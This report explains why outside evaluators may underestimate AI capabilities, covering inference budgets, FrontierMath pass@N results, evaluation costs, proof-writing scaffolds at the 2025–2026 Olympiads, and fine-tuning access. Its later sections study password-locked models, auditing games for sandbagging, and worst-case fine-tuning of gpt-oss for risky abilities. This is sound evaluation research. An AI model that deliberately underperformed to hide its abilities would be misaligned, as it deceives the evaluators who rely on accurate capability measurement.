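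Newer models made better use of long attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, newer models gained more from each increase in budget. They solved harder tasks, and more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens. An outsider who keeps last year's token limit will therefore tend to underestimate this year's models more than last year's. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, newer models scored higher but gained hardly any more from each increase in budget than older ones did.

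A more elaborate scaffold might produce larger gains or make a flat curve rise. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the test had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

Published results often omit the inference budget. Of the 61 papers, company reports and leaderboard pages that McFadyen and colleagues collected on these benchmarks, 69% did not report a token limit, 93% did not report a cost limit, and 46% did not report how many submissions the model could make.

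### GPT-5's 32 runs on FrontierMath

An older experiment tested repeated attempts on many more problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. Answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so a guess would hardly ever be right.

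| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

GPT-5's gains in pass@N shrank with each doubling of attempts, and Epoch AI estimated that the score would level off below 50%. Studies of other benchmarks had found a constant gain per doubling, which would have brought GPT-5 to 56% after 32 attempts and close to 100% after enough further attempts.

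As a check, the organisation picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each one 100 more times. It failed all 1,000 attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt on these ten problems was very probably below 0.3%.

Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in a thousand attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. An outsider with 32 attempts would have only about a 3% chance of seeing a solution.

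Access to a tool made more difference than extra attempts did. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could search the web, and in 16 runs it solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Overall, 57% of the problems were solved at least once in the runs Epoch AI had on file from many models.

Errors in the test caused part of GPT-5's plateau. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five deleted ones in these tiers. The 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in only 10% of problems. If the answer key is wrong, p is 0 at any budget for a model that solves the problem correctly. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times may have had wrong answer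 keys.

Later models also passed GPT-5's ceiling within a year. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the uncorrected problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That was more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on the corrected version, where a model may submit one answer and use a million tokens per problem. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set. GPT-5's flat curve therefore did not mean that the remaining problems were beyond language models.

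### What a full evaluation costs

OpenAI supplied the credits for GPT-5's 32 runs (9,280 attempts). Few outsiders could pay for such an experiment at current prices. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. With a limit of a million tokens per problem, one run on the 285 private problems now in Tiers 1–3 could cost up to $14,250, and 32 runs up to $456,000. Actual bills would be much lower, because most attempts stop early and many tokens are input.

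The price of input depends on how much of it the model has already processed. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has stored from the previous step. At AISI's limits, testing one model on SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $30,000 if nearly all the tokens were stored input, but $300,000 if they were all new.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects the costs of many other tests. Each cost in the table is for one model or agent, except in the last row.

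| Test | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web searches and other tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

These costs are for a single run. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, enough to measure how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000. An outsider with little money will usually save by doing fewer runs, and so will be least able to tell a real gap from chance.

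Tests of short answers are much cheaper than tests of agents. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes a mathematics benchmark for which a small team spent about $290 on computing and $1,750 on writing the problems. Such tests can also be shortened a great deal. In MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge benchmark, 100 questions can stand in for all 14,000 with an error of about 2%. The best method for agent tests cuts their cost by a factor of only two to three and a half. The cost of testing agents also rises steeply with the length of the task. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, doubling the number of messages an agent could send often more than doubled the tokens it used. The benchmark cost $11,364 in model fees to develop.

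A test can be affordable even if each attempt is expensive, as long as it has few tasks. An attempt at The Last Ones costs about $80, so AISI could test a model five times for around $400. A government institute can easily afford that, and so could many university groups if they had the test. But *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of evaluating AI capabilities thoroughly at millions of dollars a year. That is a small expense for a frontier developer, but most academic groups could not pay it.

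Outsiders who can wait will pay less. Cottier found that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so an experiment that costs $200,000 today might cost between about $220 and $22,000 in a year. Waiting lets outsiders confirm that a level of performance is possible, usually with a newer model, but it doesn't help them check a claim before the developer releases the model or a government has to act on the claim.

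Spending more does not guarantee a better score. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. On GAIA, an agent that cost $2,828 scored 28.5%, half the score of one that cost $1,686. These agents used different models and scaffolds, so the figures do not show what a larger budget would do for any one of them. But the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also found that raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most of its comparisons.

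### When money explains a gap

An outsider can test whether spending is a plausible explanation for a score without knowing how much the developer spent. The logs of a finished run record when each attempt succeeded, so the outsider can use them to calculate AISI's measure g at no extra cost.

Suppose the outsider's score is 20 points lower than the developer's. If scores rise by 11.7 points for each tenfold increase in the inference budget, as on FrontierMath, the developer would need about 50 times the outsider's budget to produce that gap, or more if gains shrank at higher budgets. A large company could easily spend 50 times as much. At SWE-Bench Pro's rate of one point per tenfold increase, the developer would need 10^20 times the budget, which is impossible, so something else must account for the gap, such as a different checkpoint, special training, a better scaffold or a more generous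 submission rule.

The reasons attempts fail also help show whether a larger budget would raise a score. On TerminalBench without feedback, about a third of AISI's attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens, and a larger budget might have made some of them succeed. On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, over 90% ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens in the same scaffold would not have helped these attempts, but a fresh attempt or a scaffold that suggested other approaches might have worked.

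A recent test on open problems separates the effect of spending from the effect of the model more clearly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 difficult conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from the hundreds of unsolved problems Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and the total rose to five.

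| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The paper puts the cost of the original run at roughly $20,000, which is 68 times the $300 limit. But GPT-6 Astra had no published price at the time, and the software used a cheaper model's price. Attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the run must have cost about $37,000. The model also disproved conjecture 1 in that run, but this cost $405, which was over the limit, so the researchers did not count it. The later attempts therefore settled only two conjectures that the first run had not.

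An outsider with $300 per problem could have wrongly concluded that GPT-6 Astra was incapable of solving those conjectures. Two to five attempts at each of the 56 others made no difference. That may have been too few attempts, but the results suggest that the model's chance of success was low on most of those 56.

Other solutions appeared a few weeks later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's unreleased model had needed the equivalent of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result. The Erdős problems may have taken more than the average, and Adamczewski and Bloom made their task harder by requiring a Lean proof within the budget. But unless OpenAI used far more compute on these problems than on the rest, the outsiders' main disadvantage was not having the model.

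## Scaffolds and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In an independent test of publicly available models, the best one had earned less than a third of the marks. Before the end of the month, two outside researchers used a better scaffold to get proofs of five of the six problems from that model, with hints on two of them. The low score had greatly understated what the public model could do, although the researchers had not reproduced either company's system.

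### A loop of solving, checking and revising

A scaffold can call a model many times and give it a different job each time. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold of this kind for writing proofs, in which the same model does every job.

1. The model gets the problem and writes a proof. The prompt asks for rigour and tells the model to report a partial result if it can't find a full solution.
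2. The model reviews its proof and tries to improve it.
3. With a new prompt, the model acts as a grader. It goes through the proof step by step and lists the faults, but must not repair them. A *critical error* breaks the argument, while a *justification gap* is a step that may be true but lacks a good enough reason.
4. The model can then review the list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
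6. The scaffold accepts a proof that passes five checks out of five, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

The loop helps partly by organising the work and partly by increasing the inference budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best widely available model at the time, could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all in step 1. Each later step gives it a new allowance.

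The five checks protect against a grader that overlooks errors. If one check misses a fatal error 30% of the time, five independent checks would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But sound proofs can fail too. If each check wrongly finds an error in a sound proof 10% of the time, only 59% of sound proofs will pass all five, and the model will waste tokens revising the others.

The checks are not independent, because the same model does them all. After long use, Huang and Yang had the impression that their grader seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it missed them.

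### What developers keep private

Scaffolds for programming work in a similar way, except that the model can run the code to check it. Anthropic described a simple one with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In one example, the model wrote a script to reproduce a reported bug, changed the program, and reran the script to see whether the bug was gone. This took 12 steps, though some tasks took more than 100.

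An outsider could easily copy that scaffold, but developers sometimes add parts that nobody else has. In 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave two scores for each of its new models on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Two-tool scaffold | With parallel attempts and selection | Additional problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | About 35 |
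| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | About 38 |

For the higher scores, Anthropic ran several attempts at each problem and discarded any that broke the program's visible tests. An internal scoring model then chose the best of the rest. Outsiders could have run parallel attempts and discarded the failures, but Anthropic did not say how many attempts it ran, so they would have had to guess. They would also have needed a substitute for the scoring model, and a poor one would have lost some of the gain by choosing wrong fixes over right ones.

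An outside evaluator's scaffold can also hold scores down. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it used for the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores improved significantly, and its main graph now leaves out the earlier results. Epoch AI's setup therefore accounted for part of the gap between developers' scores and those earlier results.

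### Two gold-level announcements

Olympiad contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. Answers must include proofs. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. In 2025 a contestant needed 35 points for a gold medal.

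OpenAI announced a score of 35 on 19 July. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the company had not entered the competition. It ran its own test of an experimental model on the problems, with the contestants' time limits and no internet or other tools. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who graded each proof.

Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its proofs by the criteria they used for students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe how the company prepared its model:

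- It trained the model further on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data.
- It gave the model a selected collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems.
- It added general hints on Olympiad problems to the instructions.
- It had the model explore several solutions at once and combine them before answering.

Google's system therefore differed from its public models in task-specific training and scaffold, and probably in inference budget. Google didn't say in the announcement how much computing the system used.

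Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google's score and praised the clarity of its proofs. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing was used, whether humans were involved, and whether the results could be reproduced. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports the same warning. Google acknowledged that the official review did not cover its "system, processes, or underlying model".

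Google's proofs were graded officially, by people the company had not chosen, which gave its claim one advantage over OpenAI's. The advantage was smaller than it seemed, because both companies published their proofs and anyone with the skill could regrade them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes each company's five solutions as free of logical gaps.

Emily Riehl, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American essay, compares some AI systems to a group of students who work separately and submit only the best solution. She thinks human contestants would also do better under that rule. She also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's point that what AI can do depends on how people test it.

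### MathArena's test of public models

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems appear. A model released before a competition can't have seen its problems in training. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports using the settings each developer recommends, without further tuning, and collecting four answers to each problem. Two human judges independently grade each proof without knowing which model wrote it. The judges write their own marking scheme, since competitions usually don't publish theirs.

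For the 2025 Olympiad, MathArena also gave the models a simple scaffold. According to Epoch AI, each of a model's four answers to a problem was the winner of a knockout tournament between 32 drafts, judged by the model itself. That makes 128 drafts per problem, or 768 for the whole contest. Even so, none of the five models in the original test reached bronze level, as Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the five, at 31.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, later scored 38.1%.

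Riehl writes that none of the five models produced a completely correct solution, but according to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four answers and earned substantial partial credit on two other problems. MathArena thought the faults on those two were fairly minor and that models could soon improve a great deal.

MathArena's method gave models a better chance than a single attempt would, but its tournament could only choose among the 32 drafts. If every draft contained a gap, the winner would too, whereas a loop that revises the proof can fill the gap.

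### Huang and Yang's results

Huang and Yang ran their loop with three public models and disabled web search, code and all other tools. The points in the table below are MathArena's percentages converted to the Olympiad's scale.

| Model | MathArena's score, best of 32 drafts | Points out of 42 | Problems solved with Huang and Yang's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13.3 | 5 of 6 |
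| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 9.0 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 16.0 | 5 of 6 |

All three models failed on Problem 6, as OpenAI's and Google's systems had. Gemini gave the obvious answer, 4048, and then wrote a faulty proof that no smaller number was possible. Huang and Yang give their success rate as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.

They got these results in stages. Their first version, in July, used only Gemini. It solved Problems 3, 4 and 5 without help, but the prompts suggested mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) for Problem 2. These are general methods, but knowing which one to use can save a contestant a lot of time.

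Counting the two hinted solutions, Gemini had 35 points by then, the same as the companies' systems. Its score was 21 without them, which closes only about a third of the gap between 13.3 and 35. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, left the code unchanged, and got proofs of both problems using more compute. This supports their view that the hints had mainly shortened the search. They added Grok-4 and GPT-5, also without hints, in the 1 October version.

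GPT-5 came out after the Olympiad and may have been trained on its problems. Huang and Yang reply that such training would have raised MathArena's score for GPT-5 as well. This concern doesn't apply to the Gemini and Grok results, since both models were released before the contest.

A more serious limitation is that Huang and Yang checked the Olympiad proofs themselves. They ran the loop "some number of times" for each problem without saying how many, so readers can't calculate how often it succeeds. In August Epoch AI pointed out that the experiment had not been registered in advance and that nobody had independently verified the result. However, Huang and Yang published the proofs, prompts and code, so others could grade the proofs or run the loop on new problems.

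MathArena did the second of these on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop, which would have ranked third among the 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 92nd. Huang and Yang attribute the lower score to the model alone, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, lists it as the best of 32 drafts. If so, the loop gained 37 points over a method that already used many attempts. This result is the strongest evidence for the loop because other people ran it and graded the results, on problems its designers had not seen.

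Both human skill and software contributed to the original result. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up from July 2025, the researchers say that someone without a mathematical background would find it hard to get the same score, and that they checked the solutions carefully. They also promise to release an automatic version soon, which suggests that a person handled some steps in the first runs.

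Gemini in Huang and Yang's loop scored the same as the companies' systems, but the companies' systems may have been much stronger. The contest could not have shown such a difference, because Problem 6 was much harder than the other five. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale that Epoch AI used in its analysis. He rated the five solved problems from 5 to 25 and Problem 6 at 50, a rating he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. A system that could barely solve problems rated 25 would score 35 points, and so would one that could solve problems rated 45.

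Epoch AI thought the companies' main achievement was reliability, since each system had one submission per problem and made no mistakes on five of them. Huang and Yang did not show that their loop could match that reliability. Their experiment also can't measure how much Google's extra training contributed, because their version of Gemini lacked it.

### The public version of Deep Think

Google later offered the public what it called a "variation" of its gold-medal model. In Google's internal tests, this version scored 61% on the 2025 Olympiad, about 26 of 42 points and equivalent to a bronze medal, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned the report, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

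As with o3, customers got a weaker version than the one publicized. Here the developer's own figure shows the difference, so if an outsider failed to get a gold-level score from public Deep Think, that would be no reason to doubt the July result.

Epoch AI's own Olympiad test used two harder problems from 2024. Deep Think tried each one ten times and solved neither. On one problem it gave the right final answer four times, but with completely wrong reasoning. Both problems were public before the model's training ended, so a success might have come from memory. The failures reveal a weakness, though ten attempts per problem are too few to rule out an occasional success.

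Google offered Deep Think only through an app, so nobody outside Google could easily run it in a loop like Huang and Yang's. For another part of its test, Epoch AI had four people enter 350 problems by hand over several days. Huang and Yang left out Deep Think, Grok-4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro because they had no API and did not let users turn off web search. Huang and Yang therefore could not test whether their scaffold would raise the public Deep Think from bronze to gold.

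MathArena did get access to the gold-medal variant and tested it on the university competition alongside Huang and Yang's loop. Such access lets outsiders measure the model on new problems, but they can't use it to confirm how much computing or human help went into the Olympiad run.

### The 2026 Olympiad

By July 2026 the best public models could solve all six problems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks for their models, and that seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its answers to the organisers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

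Another entry has a much fuller public record. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that entered officially and scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. The system found its six submitted proofs within 100 minutes, using about 707 million generated tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours, which implies nearly 900 GPUs running at once. An academic group with four GPUs of the same kind would need about 15 days to do the same computation.

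This entry also shows the risk of relying on models as graders. Both the system's own checker and a separate jury of models credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point. The jury lacked the official marking schemes, as do most outsiders who use models to grade proofs.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares how several models did on the 2026 problems with their developers' own coding agents and with AutoFyn, a scaffold that stayed the same for every model. Another model audited each proof, and three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0. Claude Fable 5 solved all the problems with either scaffold. AutoFyn did not enable the less capable models to solve Problem 3, which they failed in all 18 of their runs.

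The Olympiad leaves the strongest models little room to improve, so these results may understate how much scaffolds still help them. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a scaffold that solved formal versions of all six problems, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3. On Lean-Eval, a harder set of 304 formal problems, the same scaffold solved 251 with GPT-5.6, whose official score was 112.

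## Training done only inside the company

Besides building a scaffold, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, a developer can train the model further for a task. Most disputed claims are about closed models, which outsiders can hardly train. In some experiments, training on a single solved example raised a model's score by tens of points, so an outsider who can't train a model may badly underestimate what it can do.

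### What a developer can do with the weights

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer gives the model problems with good solutions, which a person or another model must supply, and training adjusts the weights to make those solutions more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems itself, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. This requires no written solutions, but it works only if some of the model's attempts succeed.

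The developer also has versions of the model that it does not sell. A *base model* has learned to continue text but has not been trained further for use as a product. A *helpful-only* model follows instructions, including dangerous ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to test for dangerous abilities. Developers either prompt a helpful-only model, which they can reuse for many tests, or fine-tune a model for one dangerous task.

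### What outsiders can train

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on its own machines. OpenAI is closing its service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and in July it shut out existing ones that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Even before the closure, according to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. Fine-tuned copies also disappear when OpenAI retires the original model, which for GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027.

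Other fine-tuning services have also lagged behind the newest models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes fine-tuning for what was then Anthropic's smallest model, and *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists that model. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that Google was about to retire it and did not yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model.

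A service may also limit how much of the model a customer can change. Google Cloud describes *adapter tuning*, which updates a relatively small share of the model's parameters (the numbers in its weights). Updating so few may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95% of it. Adapters are more likely to fall short when the model has to learn a lot of new material.

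With open-weight models, outsiders can use either kind of training and change every parameter. They can also rent the service, since Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers full fine-tuning of models such as Llama 3.1. They are limited by hardware, data and skill. But training Llama well doesn't help them check what OpenAI or Anthropic got from a closed model.

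### Abilities hidden behind a password

To find out how well fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They used the password only to measure the hidden performance, and tried to recover that performance without it.

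Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and most of the weak ones had 1 billion. The tasks included 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. In a fourth task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance when answers were long. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. With enough examples, the models came close to the scores they got with the password on every task except explaining faulty code.

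The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level, regardless of the number of examples. Developers face this problem too. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that a low score after such training is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

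They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good solutions but a program can recognise them. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming but worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem.

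These locks may be easier to undo than real obstacles, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do well on the same tasks before hiding the ability. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock.

### Later tests with locked models

Other researchers have since built harder cases. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) developed a new way of training models with password-protected abilities. They compared several methods of eliciting those abilities and found that fine-tuning worked best.

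*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect models that sandbag, or hide their true ability. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two correctly.

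The training worked much better than the detection. For each test, the team fine-tuned the model on one transcript of Claude solving a task. This always lifted one of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, above its password-level score. The team ran out of time to try it on the other model, Oak, in the test where it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

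But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so undoing the lock could not account for most of the gain. Training also raised some scores of models that weren't hiding anything, in two cases by 10 points. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the transcript. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest, which would have inflated the gains somewhat. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a 10-point gain after fine-tuning whether the model had been holding back.

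Methods other than fine-tuning can also require the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes one that works on the model's internal activity. It needs only about 40 pairs of recordings, with one recording in each pair taken while the model answers honestly. For the eleven password-locked models in the experiments, the researchers got the honest recordings by using the password, which an outside evaluator would not have.

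### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss 120B in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make it through further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to train the model for biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

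For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and held back the professional-level ones for testing. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error. None of the models they tested completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as training on solutions from a forerunner of o3, added at most four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. They attribute many failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon, which OpenAI's earlier training had tried to correct.

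Scores in biology rose much more, but partly because the trained model no longer refused to answer. The released model had scored zero on one test solely because of refusals. The trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even with a "field-leading training stack" the model did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk.

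Outsiders could repeat only parts of this study.

| Part of the study | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The released weights; OpenAI used a slightly earlier checkpoint |
| Hacking exercises | The originals, from public competitions |
| Biology training data | Some public sets, but not OpenAI's internal ones |
| Training software | Their own or public software, not OpenAI's |
| Comparison with o3 in biology | The o3 on sale, not the helpful-only version OpenAI used |
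| Trained models | Nothing; OpenAI withheld them |

An outside group could prove the estimate too low by training the public weights to a higher score, but failing to do so would not confirm the estimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so even they may have missed some of what the model could do. They also did not train the rival open-weight models, so their comparison probably understates what those models could do with training.

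### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Suppose a model scores 1% on a task before training and 60% afterwards. The training may have unlocked an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference matters for safety. People with few resources may be able to unlock an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more data and computing. The two cases can look the same before training, since the model fails the task either way.

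*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a given budget. Training is elicitation if it makes those behaviours more reliable and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. Without a budget, almost any behaviour would count as accessible, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.

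Their mathematics shows why a large gain can still be elicitation. Reinforcement learning often rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148. A success rate of 1% becomes 60%, even though the model has only become more likely to give answers it already gave. A success rate of one in a million becomes about 0.015%, and a success rate of zero doesn't change.

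Some solutions require a long series of unlikely steps, so a model may almost never reach them by ordinary sampling. Li and Liu recognise that training can help a model find such solutions by using a search program, rewards for partial progress, new tools or solved examples from a stronger source.

Running the original model many times is a practical test of whether training added an ability or elicited one the model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did this with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. This suggests that the training elicited abilities the base models already had. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ways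 of reasoning.

### The test on a small example

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used a task simple enough to control what each model had learned. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 41726 into 17264 and then 47264. Each problem combines two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Qu taught small models each operation separately, gave some of the models examples of combinations, and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows results on 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each.

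| Model and earlier training | Before: one attempt | Before: at least one success in 64 | After: one attempt | After: at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no combinations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
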